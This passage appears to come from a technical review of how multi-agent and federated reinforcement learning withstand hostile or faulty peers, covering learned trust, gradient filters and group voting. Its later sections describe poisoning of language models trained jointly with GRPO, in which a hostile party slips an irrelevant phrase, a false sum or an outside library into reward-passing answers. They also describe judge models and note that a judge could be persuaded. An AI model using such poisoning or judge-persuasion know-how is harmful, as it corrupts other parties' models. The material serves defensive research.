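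Learned weights matter more when a peer is hostile. In the room task, Derstroff and colleagues added an agent that always suggested moving away from the goal. Agents are rewarded only at the goal, so until they reach it, following bad advice earns the same reward as following good advice. The group still learned faster than a lone agent, and choosing advisers by their learned weights substantially improved the group's results.

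The learners could detect the hostile agent only through their own value estimates. Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Five steps from the goal, a step towards it is worth 0.9⁴ = 0.656 and a step away is worth 0.9⁶ = 0.531, so the bad advice scores −0.125. A learner whose estimates are all still zero gives both steps the same score. When rewards come late, trust based on results therefore depends mostly on the learner's own estimates.

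In another test, two learners shared a group with a trained expert and a novice, neither of which was still learning. The learners soon stopped following the novice and mostly followed the expert. When one of the learners overtook the expert, they switched to following the better agent.

Derstroff and colleagues conclude that groups can isolate malicious peers, and that honest but weak peers can still improve the others. In FedHQL, however, two good agents did slightly worse than they did alone when the server used the plain mean. The way the groups share can explain the difference. A weak peer's suggestion adds variety to what the others try, and they can ignore that peer next time. In FedHQL, a weak agent's value counts for a fifth of the mean every time.

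However, the experiments don't compare a group with and without one weak peer. The weak peers in the main tests were fellow learners that improved over time, and the learners avoided the novice that never improved. Lone agents scored highest on two robot tasks, which also suggests that advice can slow good learners, though the scores varied a lot between runs.

### The price of finding out

An agent has to follow bad advice at least occasionally to learn that it is bad. Suppose a hostile peer has a combined weight of −1, while the agent itself and two good peers each have +1. The agent follows the hostile peer on 4% of steps at a temperature of 1, and on 0.6% at a temperature of 0.5. Even if it did so on only 1% of steps, it would have just a 0.7% chance of never following the hostile peer in a 500-step episode. Each wrong step adds two moves in the room, but a single wrong step next to a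 cliff could end the episode.

*Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2022) is a theoretical study of agents choosing among slot machines. Each agent tests its own share of the machines and recommends the best one it knows to its neighbours. With 100 machines and 20 honest agents, each agent loses about as much in the long run as if it had explored only 5 machines instead of 100. A single malicious agent can cancel this benefit by repeatedly recommending bad machines.

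*Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) introduced the defence of blocking a neighbour for a while if its recommendation turns out badly. Each malicious neighbour then adds only about one machine to the 5. But rewards are noisy, so honest agents also block one another by accident. Vial and colleagues prove that when honest agents form a line and share one malicious neighbour, news of the best machine can take time doubly exponential in the number of agents to reach the far end. In their simulations of networks with about a quarter of all possible links, agents using the original rule could do worse than if they had learned alone.

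Their solution is to let an agent block a neighbour only when its own view of which machine is best has not changed recently, because an agent whose view is still changing can't reliably judge others. With this rule, only malicious agents directly linked to an honest agent affect its long-run losses.

A peer can also be reliable in some states and not in others. Peer Learning keeps one trust value per peer, so a peer that helps in half the states and misleads in the other half can end up with a middling trust value that applies in all of them. The critic's weight depends on the state, so it can correct for this, but only once the critic is accurate.

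Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, studied this problem in a harder setting, where the learner sees evaluators' scores for its actions but not the true rewards. Of the ten evaluators, two were honest, three were honest in half of all situations and inverted their scores in the rest, and five praised everything. Taking the median of the scores worked even worse than trusting them all. Ghasemi and Crowley's learner instead used occasional checks against the truth to estimate how far to trust each evaluator in each kind of situation. The method worked when about 5% of rounds were checked but failed when fewer than 1% were.

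They also state a theorem that no learner can do without such checks when most evaluators may lie. For example, suppose two of ten evaluators are honest. If left is best, the two honest ones favour left and the eight liars favour right. If right is best, the two honest ones and six liars favour right, and the other two liars favour left. The learner receives two votes for left and eight for right in both cases, so it cannot tell from the votes which is best. (In the printed proof, the liars send the same scores in both cases, which would let the learner tell the cases apart. Splitting the liars as above fixes this.) Agents in Peer Learning have an advantage because the environment gives them a true reward after every step.

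The shared leaderboard spreads warnings quickly, but it also spreads errors, because every entry includes the reporting agent's estimate of the next state's value. At γ = 0.99, an agent whose critic overestimates every value by 100 would add 99 to the score of each peer it follows. Subtracting the agent's estimate for its own choice, which is also 100 too high, reduces the error to −1.

That correction does not stop a hostile agent from inventing results. With a trust rate of 0.99, a single false result of 100 almost erases what the honest agents have recorded about a peer, and the record stays that way until one of them follows that peer again. The adversary in the room gave bad advice but did not falsify the leaderboard.

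### Learning what to avoid

Agents that are still learning often know which actions fail before they know which ones work. *Cautiously-Optimistic Knowledge Sharing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ba, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this in a method called CONS, for agents that act in the same environment. An agent that wants advice sends the others its observation. A peer replies only if it has seen that observation more often or knows of a more valuable action there. It reports its best and worst actions, its probability of taking each, and a measure of its own standing called prestige.

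The student does not obey. It raises the probability of an action that a teacher recommends and lowers the probability of one that a teacher warns against. For a student that assigns probability $p$ to an action, the new value is

$$p + w_p \sum_k w_k\, \eta\,(p_k^{\text{best}} - p) + w_n \sum_l w_l\, \eta\,(p_l^{\text{worst}} - p).$$

Here $w_k$ and $w_l$ are the teachers' weights, and η, between 0 and 1, sets how far the student moves. The first sum covers only teachers that rate the action best and give it a higher probability than the student does. The second covers only teachers that rate it worst and give it a lower probability than the student does.

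The weights on warnings and recommendations, $w_n$ and $w_p$, always add up to 1. When sharing starts, at episode 5,000, warnings have all the weight. In one of the test tasks $w_n$ is then 5,000 divided by the episode number, so it falls to 0.5 by episode 10,000 and 0.1 by episode 50,000. Suppose that the student gives action A a probability of 0.4 and action B 0.35, and that its only teacher calls A its worst action, with a probability of 0.05, and B its best, with 0.8. With η = 0.5, the student's numbers change as follows:

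| Episode | A, which the teacher warns against | B, which the teacher recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 0.400 | 0.350 |
| 5,000 | 0.225 | 0.350 |
| 10,000 | 0.313 | 0.463 |
| 50,000 | 0.383 | 0.553 |

The student then rescales the numbers into probabilities and either takes the most likely action or drops the least likely ones and draws from the rest. The rescaling flattens the differences, so even a student that is certain of one action out of five takes it only about 68% of the time when it uses advice. At the next step, the student calculates its probabilities again from its own Q-values, so the changes last for one decision and bad advice never enters its value estimates directly.

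Ba and colleagues tested CONS against misleading advice from peers who were still learning, rather than from hostile agents. In their gold-mining task, an agent can pick up stones worth 0.3 each, or dig for ten steps, losing 1 per step, to get a piece of gold worth 30. Digging nets 20 in ten steps, while collecting stones earns at most 3. But an agent that stops digging after nine steps has lost 9, so most agents first learn to collect stones and then recommend it to others.

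This habit spread through the team under AdHocTD, an earlier method in which students do exactly what their teachers suggest. The CONS team matched AdHocTD's performance in half as many episodes and then overtook it, while making 30% as many requests for advice. Its lead was larger in a harder version in which digging took up a third of each episode. CONS also did best in a treasure hunt where agents must open boxes in pairs and most boxes are empty.

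Ba and colleagues tested which part of the method mattered most by removing parts of it in the easier gold-mining task. Agents that shared only warnings did better than agents that shared only recommendations, and agents that shared both did best. Caution can slow early learning when there is no trap to avoid. In a task about cleaning a river so that apples grow, CONS learned more slowly at first than I2Q, a method without advice, but CONS finished ahead. Ba and colleagues say that strict obedience would be better where the best strategy is obvious.

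### Confidence can mislead

CONS weights teachers by prestige rather than learning from results which ones to trust. A teacher's prestige is its confidence, meaning how strongly it prefers some actions over others, multiplied by the square root of the number of times it has seen the observation. If two teachers both have a confidence of 0.5 and have seen the observation 400 and 100 times, their prestige is 10 and 5. The weights depend exponentially on prestige, so the first teacher gets 148 times the weight of the second. A badly configured agent that has high confidence and has seen the observation many times would outweigh the others, and a hostile agent could report any prestige it chose.

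*Learning Whom to Trust* (Bontemps and Banerjee, 2026) simulates agents that choose repeatedly between two options and give more weight to neighbours who decided quickly and on strong evidence. When neighbours had moderate influence, groups corrected their mistakes faster than groups whose agents paid little attention to one another. When neighbours had strong influence, a few early, confident errors could lock everyone into the worse option, even though all the agents had started out neutral.

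In *CCKS*, Zu, Lv and colleagues (2026) changed how students pick their teachers. Each agent learns to summarise the overall situation from its own partial view, and the student favours teachers whose summaries resemble its own. The student draws its own action, but draws again if the teachers rate that action among the lowest. In a strategy game and simulated football, over five runs each, these agents learned faster than agents using CONS or AdHocTD.

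The weight of a teacher in CCKS depends on $-d \times H$, where $d$ is the difference between the two summaries and $H$ is the teacher's uncertainty. Because $d$ and $H$ are multiplied, a teacher with no uncertainty gets the highest possible score, however different its situation. The student also adds a multiple of the teachers' rating to its reward, so bad advice enters the learning target, and bootstrapping can spread it to other states. Neither Peer Learning nor CONS allows this. Zu and colleagues did not test a persistently bad teacher.

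### Working out how good an adviser is

An agent that already knows its task well can recognise bad advice without following it. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, assume that an adviser suggests an action worth $Q$ with probability proportional to $e^{qQ}$, where $q$ is the adviser's quality. An adviser with $q = 0$ picks at random, and one with a high $q$ nearly always picks the best action. The agent starts with a probability for each possible quality and updates these probabilities after every suggestion.

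One bad suggestion can change an agent's opinion of an adviser more than one good suggestion can. Suppose three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, and the agent thinks the adviser is equally likely to be random ($q = 0$) or good ($q = 5$). A random adviser suggests each action a third of the time, while a good one suggests the best action 99% of the time. If the adviser suggests the best action, the probability that it is good rises from 50% to 75%. If it suggests the worst, the probability falls to almost zero.

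In a simulated chase after a target that is usually out of sight, an agent without advice scored −10.7 on average. An agent that always obeyed a poor adviser ($q = 1$) scored −13.7, but one that learned the adviser's quality scored −8.0. These results are better evidence than Peer Learning's that a weak but honest adviser can help if the learner discounts its advice correctly.

When asking for advice used up a move, an agent that wrongly assumed its random adviser was good ($q = 5$) asked 21.6 times per chase and scored −15.0. An agent that learned the adviser's quality asked 0.33 times and scored −11.3. Asmar and Kochenderfer also tested an agent that assumed the adviser's quality could change at any moment. It adapted faster when the quality did change, but it asked the random adviser 5.75 times and scored −12.6. Asmar and Kochenderfer had computed the action values for all these agents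 beforehand. A novice has no such values, so it faces the same problem as a Peer Learning agent with an untrained critic.

In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) trained a student to find a goal that moved every ten episodes. The student followed all of its teacher's advice, and when the teacher was wrong, it recommended the worst possible action. Without a teacher, the student's average reward was −15.8. A teacher that was always available and always right raised this to 9.2, and one that was available 60% of the time and right 60% of the time raised it to 0.5. If the teacher was available or right less than about 60% of the time, the student did no better than it did alone.

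In a second experiment, the student chose among five teachers by the total reward associated with each, and 93% of the time it picked the teacher with the smallest reward for reaching the goal. Mesto and Cruz attribute this to that teacher's small penalty for each step, which gave it a self-reinforcing early lead. This can't be the whole explanation, because another teacher had an even smaller penalty and a larger goal reward, and the student rarely chose it. Still, choosing by total reward favours whichever teacher leads early. Peer Learning avoids this by giving the most weight to recent results and continuing to try other peers.

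Language models that work in groups also tend to follow misleading peers. Zhou, Song and colleagues (*Epistemic Context Learning*, 2026) gave each model a record of its peers' past answers and had it write a profile of each peer before answering. A small model with these records did better than a model eight times its size without them.

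## Sharing policy updates or training samples instead of values

An agent that takes advice still learns from what happens next. Agents can also share policy updates, in which case they all train one policy. A harmful update reaches every agent at once and changes which states they visit, and so what they learn from in the next round.

### What a policy update is

In policy-gradient methods, the policy is usually a neural network that gives the probability of each action. After a run through the task, an agent calculates which small change to the network's weights would make the actions it took more likely, and multiplies that change by the total reward of the run. The average over many runs estimates the gradient, the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest. In a federation, each agent sends its estimate to the server, which combines the estimates, updates the policy and sends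 it back to the agents.

Sharing policy updates avoids some of the problems of sharing values. All agents use the same network and start each round from the same weights, so none can have an unsuitable network, as an agent can in FedHQL, or fall behind the others in training. In the basic method, errors also don't spread through bootstrapping, because each update uses the rewards of whole runs. But a faulty or hostile agent can still send a false update or compute its update from false rewards. *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Etesami and Rathi, 2024) found that false rewards lowered performance on a range of simulated tasks. The server also can't reject false updates as easily as it can reject impossible values, because it doesn't know in advance how large a correct update should be.

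Honest updates are also very noisy. In the left/right example, the rewards are 10 and 8. Suppose the policy chooses each action with equal probability and has a single weight that sets the probability of going left. A run that goes left then gives a gradient estimate of +5, and a run that goes right gives −4. The true gradient is their average, +0.5, so each estimate is off by 4.5, nine times the true value. Subtracting a typical reward of 9 from each reward before estimating the gradient would remove the noise in this example, but estimates from long runs with random outcomes would still be noisy.

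### Filtering updates by distance

Two years before FedHQL, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, built a method called FedPG-BR for this setting. It treats each update as a point in space, with one coordinate for each weight in the network. A round works as follows:

1. The server sends the policy to all $N$ agents. Each honest agent completes $B$ runs and returns the average of its gradient estimates.
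2. The server finds the updates that lie within a set distance of more than half of all updates. It averages them and picks the one closest to that average as a reference.
3. It keeps every update within the same distance of the reference and averages those.
4. If it has kept fewer updates than there should be honest agents, it repeats steps 2 and 3 with a larger distance.
5. It takes several small steps with the result, using runs of its own to correct the gradient as the policy changes.

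Fewer than half of the agents may be Byzantine, so an update within a set distance of more than half of the others is within that distance of at least one honest update. The reference is such an update, and the server keeps only updates within the set distance of it. Every update the server keeps is therefore at most twice the set distance from an honest one.

How much protection this gives depends on the set distance, which in turn depends on the noise. Fan and colleagues assume that the estimate from a single run is never farther than some distance $G$ from the true gradient. Averages over $B$ runs lie closer together. With probability at least 1 − δ, all honest updates are within

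$$2G\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2N/\delta)}{B}}$$

of one another, and the server uses this as its set distance. In the left/right example $G$ is 4.5. With ten agents and δ = 0.05, the distance is 3.1 if each agent completes 100 runs per round and 0.31 if each completes 10,000.

Suppose three of the ten agents send −2. If each agent has 100 runs, the filter keeps these updates because they lie within 3.1 of the honest updates, which are near +0.5. The average is then −0.25, so the policy shifts towards right, the worse action. If each agent has 10,000 runs, an update must be above about −0.2 to pass, so the average is at worst about +0.3 and the policy shifts towards left. As with the trimmed mean for shared values, the filter works well only after each agent has averaged away most of its own noise.

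The server's own runs in step 5 also reduce noise. Once the policy has changed, the agents' average still describes the old policy. The server completes a few runs with the new policy, uses them to estimate the gradients of both policies, and adds the difference to the agents' average. Chance affects both estimates in much the same way, so its effects largely cancel in the difference. To estimate the old policy's gradient from the new policy's runs, the server reweights each run by how likely the old policy would have been to produce it.

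### What the filter guarantees and how it did in tests

Fan and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds the expected squared length of the gradient is at most

$$\frac{C}{TB^{1/3}} + \frac{8G^2}{(1-\varepsilon)^2B}\left(\frac1N + 12\,\varepsilon^2 V\right),$$

where $C$ depends on the task, ε is the corrupted share and $V$ stands for $2\log(2N/\delta)$. A gradient of zero means that no small change improves the policy, which can be true of a mediocre policy too. Inside the brackets, 1/N is sampling noise and the rest is the harm from Byzantine agents. Larger batches of runs shrink both.

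Each agent then needs a number of runs proportional to $N^{-2/3} + \varepsilon^{4/3}$, where a lone learner's figure is 1. The figure is 0.22 for ten honest agents and 0.42 if three of the ten are Byzantine. The two terms are equal when √N of the agents are Byzantine, which is also the break-even point for shared values.

These figures leave out the constants, which matter a great deal in small groups. For ten agents, three of them Byzantine, and 100 runs per round, the theorem gives an error floor about 50 times that of a lone learner. The evidence that such a group gains anything therefore comes from the tests.

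Those tests used ten agents, three of them Byzantine, on CartPole, LunarLander and HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, with ten repetitions each. The Byzantine agents sent random numbers, acted at random, or computed the correct gradient and sent it multiplied by −2.5. The last attack nearly cancels a plain average. The ten updates add up to 7 − 3 × 2.5 = −0.5 times the correct update, so their average is a twentieth of its size and points in the wrong direction. On HalfCheetah, two methods that used plain averages did worse with the three Byzantine agents than a lone learner, and when the Byzantine agents acted at random, these methods did not learn at all. FedPG-BR did about as well as with ten honest agents.

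Fan and colleagues also gave the Byzantine agents full knowledge of the filter and let them cooperate to stay just inside its limits. The group then did slightly worse than ten honest agents but still clearly better than a lone learner on all three tasks.

### Doing without the server's runs, or without the server

FedPG-BR depends on a trusted server that can act in the environment. Ganesh, Chen and colleagues (2024) object in *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* that federated learning often rules this out for privacy reasons. They also object to an assumption about the reweighting in step 5 that nobody can check in practice, and to the modest speed-up. Even without Byzantine agents, ten agents that each need 22% of a lone learner's runs together need more than twice as many runs as the lone learner.

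In their own method, the agents reduce the noise themselves and the server only combines their updates, using any of several robust rules. It works as long as fewer than half of the agents are Byzantine. The method is guaranteed to approach the best policy overall, apart from an error that depends on what the network can represent. With the best rules, the number of runs each agent needs is proportional to 1/N + ε², leaving out logarithms, where N is the number of agents and ε is the fraction that are Byzantine. By this formula, each of 100 agents needs 2% of a lone learner's runs if ten are Byzantine, compared with 1% if all are honest.

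One of those rules averages the $N-f$ updates that lie closest together, where $f$ is the number of Byzantine agents. Finding them can require comparing every subset of that size, which is easy for ten agents with three Byzantine ones (120 subsets) but infeasible for 100 with ten (17 trillion). A trimmed mean takes little compute, but when the network has thousands of weights, its guarantee multiplies the harm term by about 360 in the group of 100, which cancels the whole gain.

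*Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues, 2024) removes the server. Every agent keeps its own copy of the policy, sends its update to all the others and combines the updates it receives with a robust rule. The robust rule alone isn't enough, because a Byzantine agent can send different updates to different agents. Their copies would then drift apart, and the agents would no longer be estimating the gradient of the same policy.

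The agents therefore finish each round with an agreement step, exchanging their policy weights several times. Each exchange at least halves the largest difference between the copies held by a large majority of the agents, so eight exchanges cut it to less than half a percent of its original size. But in a group of 13, each exchange takes 156 messages, each containing a full set of weights.

Without a server, the method tolerates fewer than a quarter Byzantine agents instead of fewer than half, and its guarantee is weaker. If the Byzantine share stays fixed, the number of runs each agent needs to reduce the gradient's length to e grows as 1/e⁴, the same rate as for a lone learner using the ordinary policy gradient. A lone learner that uses noise reduction needs a number of runs that grows only as 1/e³, so under this guarantee it has no reason to join such a group when it needs high accuracy.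 More partners help if the number of Byzantine agents stays the same.

In the tests, 13 agents, three of them Byzantine, learned CartPole and LunarLander nearly as fast as an honest group that used plain averages, and faster than a lone learner. In a group without a defence that used plain averages, agents that acted at random barely slowed learning on CartPole but prevented it on LunarLander. Testing only on an easy task can therefore miss the damage a faulty agent would do on other tasks.

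### Updates of ordinary size in a harmful direction

A distance filter limits how far the average can move, but even a small move can reverse its direction if the honest average is short. This happened in the left/right example with 100 runs, and batches in practice are often smaller.

Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, found that FedPG-BR does not stop updates of ordinary size that point in a harmful direction, though it withstood the four earlier attacks in their comparison. With nine of 30 agents Byzantine, its reward on CartPole fell from 500 to 101.4. On LunarLander, the reward of a group that took the median of each weight's update fell from 219.3 to −33.3. Byzantine agents that knew only one another's updates still cut FedPG-BR's reward on CartPole to 242.6.

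Averaging reduced noise only a little in these CartPole tests. Each agent averaged 16 runs per round, and with Fang and colleagues' settings the formula gives a set distance of about 1.5G, compared with 2G without averaging. Larger batches might have made it harder for bad updates to pass the filter, but Fang and colleagues didn't report testing them.

### Separate groups that vote

One defence limits the effect of any single filter failing. The server divides the agents into groups using a fixed scrambling of their identity numbers. Each group trains its own policy with a robust rule and exchanges nothing with the other groups. After training, every policy proposes an action for the current state, and the system takes the most common one.

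With five groups, one Byzantine agent can at worst control its own group's vote. The table shows how the vote for the original choice changes if that agent always backs the runner-up.

| Vote without an attack | One Byzantine agent | Two, in different groups | Number the vote withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 4 to 1 | 3 to 2 | 2 |
| 4 to 1 | 3 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| 3 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 4 | 0 |

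Each corrupted group can take one vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, so the vote withstands a number of corrupted groups up to half the leader's margin, rounded down. Ties go to the action listed first, so if that is the runner-up, the margin must be one vote larger to withstand the same number. This limit holds however the Byzantine agent corrupted its group and whatever size of update it sent.

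For continuous actions, such as the force on a joint, the system chooses the geometric median of the proposals, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Let $w$ be the largest distance between any policy's proposal and the system's choice before the attack. If there are five groups, one corrupted group can move the choice by at most about $2.7w$, and two can move it by at most $6w$.

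The guarantee is strongest where the policies already agree. In a state where they split three to two, one Byzantine agent can decide the action. The guarantee also protects whatever choice the groups would have made without the attack, whether or not that choice is good. Voting state by state can combine incompatible plans, such as when some policies pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right.

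In the tests, voting withstood many more Byzantine agents than its guarantee covers. Fang and colleagues again made nine of the 30 agents Byzantine, although a vote among five groups is guaranteed to withstand only two by itself. Under the attack that had cut FedPG-BR's reward on CartPole to 101.4, using FedPG-BR within the groups earned the full 500. On a pendulum task with continuous actions, agents that acted at random cut the reward of a trimmed mean to 152.7, but with five groups it reached the maximum of 1,000. Results were similar with three or seven groups, and on CartPole with 40% of the agents Byzantine. Groups that used plain averages remained vulnerable, so much of the protection must have come from the robust rule inside each group.

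Some of this protection comes from how the Byzantine agents are spread across groups. If nine of them are assigned at random to five groups of six, the chance that three groups lose their honest majority is only about 0.6%. But a typical group still has the same share of Byzantine agents as the whole federation, where the robust rules failed, so it isn't obvious why those rules worked inside the groups. *When to Intervene?* (Zheng and Chen, 2026) reports that a different attack lowered the voting system's reward when each of five groups had two Byzantine agents, so it isn't clear that voting solves the problem.

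The drawback of voting is that each policy learns from six agents instead of 30. If errors shrink with the square root of the data, its estimates are about 2.2 times as noisy. The finished system also has to run five networks for every decision. Without an attack, the voting system matched plain averaging on all three tasks, but each agent completed 5,000 to 10,000 runs, so six agents provided plenty of data. Hospitals with a few hundred patient records each would probably notice the difference. Stronger guarantees require even smaller groups. Withstanding nine Byzantine agents by the vote alone takes at least 19 groups, which leaves most of the 30 agents with one partner or none.

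The same idea works when the training data come from untrusted sources. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports that training language models on separate parts of the data and combining their outputs cut the success rate of hidden-trigger attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

### Language models that learn from one another's answers

Several parties can also train language models together by reinforcement learning. Sending a full set of updates for a large model is slow, so some systems exchange only the text that the models write. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program scores each one, for example with 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. Each answer then receives the score

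$$\frac{r - \bar r}{s},$$

where $r$ is its reward, $\bar r$ is the average reward of the group of answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation. Training makes every word of an answer with a positive score more likely and every word of an answer with a negative score less likely. The group's average does the job of a critic, so there are no value estimates to share or corrupt.

But the average makes each party's scores depend on the other parties' answers. Suppose three honest parties write nine answers in total to a question, three of them correct. Each correct answer scores +1.41 and each wrong one −0.71. If a fourth party adds three correct answers, the average rises from a third to a half, and the scores become +1 and −1. Every model now learns less from the honest parties' correct answers, even though those answers haven't changed, and half of the positive weight goes to the fourth party's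 text.

A partner that is merely weak should do little harm here. If the fourth party's three answers are all wrong, the scores become +1.73 for correct answers and −0.58 for wrong ones, so the honest correct answers count for more. Each party calculates the rewards itself, so none can claim a reward its answers didn't earn. The danger is an answer that passes the check but contains something harmful the check doesn't examine.

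*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes GRPO as essentially robust to poisoned human ratings, since it uses none, but notes that this is no longer enough when untrusted parties write the answers. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) had already shown this in *Hail to the Thief*, using four 1.5-billion-parameter copies of Qwen2.5, an open language model. Three parties were honest and one was hostile. In each round, the models produced 12 answers to each of 32 mathematics or programming questions, and each honest party then updated its own copy on everyone's answers.

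The hostile party sent answers with correct results and added unwanted content, such as an irrelevant phrase, a false sum (2 + 2 = 5), a call to an outside code library or needless length. The honest models picked up all four habits:

- The irrelevant phrase appeared in almost all of their answers within 40 rounds.
- The false sum reached about 90%.
- The outside library appeared in more than half of their programs.
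- The answers more than doubled in length.

These are averages over five repetitions. In the fastest cases, more than 60% of the honest models' answers were affected within 20 rounds. Models twice the size were also vulnerable. Withholding the correct results from the parties didn't help, because the hostile party could work out most of them.

The attack's success also depends on how the parties divide the work. If they all answer the same questions, the hostile party supplies only some of the answers in each group, and the attack fails when its share is very low. If each party chooses its own questions and supplies all the answers to them, the hostile party also controls the average that its answers are compared against. In that setup, its influence hardly dropped as its share of the group fell.

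Defences designed for shared numbers don't carry over easily to shared text. Two paragraphs have no meaningful average, and filtering out answers with unusually high rewards may discard the rare good ones that a struggling model needs to learn from. Learned trust doesn't help either, because the hostile party's answers earn full reward.

### Checking where an answer came from and what it contains

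Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. One checks whether the agreed model could have written the answer. If all parties hold identical copies of the model, a receiver can run the text through its own copy and check that each token (a word or piece of a word) was among the 50 most likely at that point. This check takes only one pass through the model, and it stopped the irrelevant phrase and the outside library.

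The check missed the false sum because "5" is among the model's 50 most likely continuations of "2 + 2 =". It also missed the needlessly long answers because the hostile party had obtained them from the agreed model itself, by asking many times and keeping the longest. In a stricter version, every party would use a publicly known random seed and software that gives identical results on every machine, so a receiver could regenerate each answer exactly and reject any that differed. Blagoev and colleagues proposed this version but did not build it.

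*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a working GRPO system with a related check. For each word, the party that writes an answer produces a four-byte fingerprint of the model's internal activity. Validators compare it with the activity of the agreed model, allowing for small differences between machines. This stops parties from using an outdated or altered model. The fingerprint shows which model processed the text, but a separate check would be needed to show that the model generated it.

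Neither check works if the parties train different models, so for that case Blagoev and colleagues used a separate language model as a judge. It reads every answer and gives zero reward to any in which it finds errors or malicious content. The judge stopped the irrelevant phrase and the outside library from spreading. The false sum spread for the first 50 rounds, then the honest models unlearned it. Needlessly long answers got through again, and Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to each task.

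A judge's reliability depended on its size and on whether it reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. The table shows the share of answers that each judge accepted. The honest answers were model solutions from the mathematics dataset.

| Judge | False sum | Irrelevant phrase | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, with reasoning | 1.5% | 3.8% | 75% |
| 14 billion parameters, verdict only | 19% | 86% | 95% |
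| 7 billion parameters, with reasoning | 7.4% | 38% | 83% |
| 32 billion parameters, with reasoning | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The judge that caught the most bad answers also rejected a quarter of the good ones. In GRPO, rejecting a good answer trains every model to avoid it. For example, if four of 12 answers are correct, each should score +1.41, but one that the judge wrongly rejects scores −0.58. The largest judge rejected the fewest honest answers but accepted more than a third of the answers containing the irrelevant phrase, perhaps because its judgments depended mainly on the mathematics.

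Using the models in training as their own judges worked poorly, because their training gives them no signal about which answers are malicious and they get the most reward by accepting everything. None of the attacks was designed to beat either defence. A hostile party could, for example, write text to persuade the judge, a test that Blagoev and colleagues left to future work.
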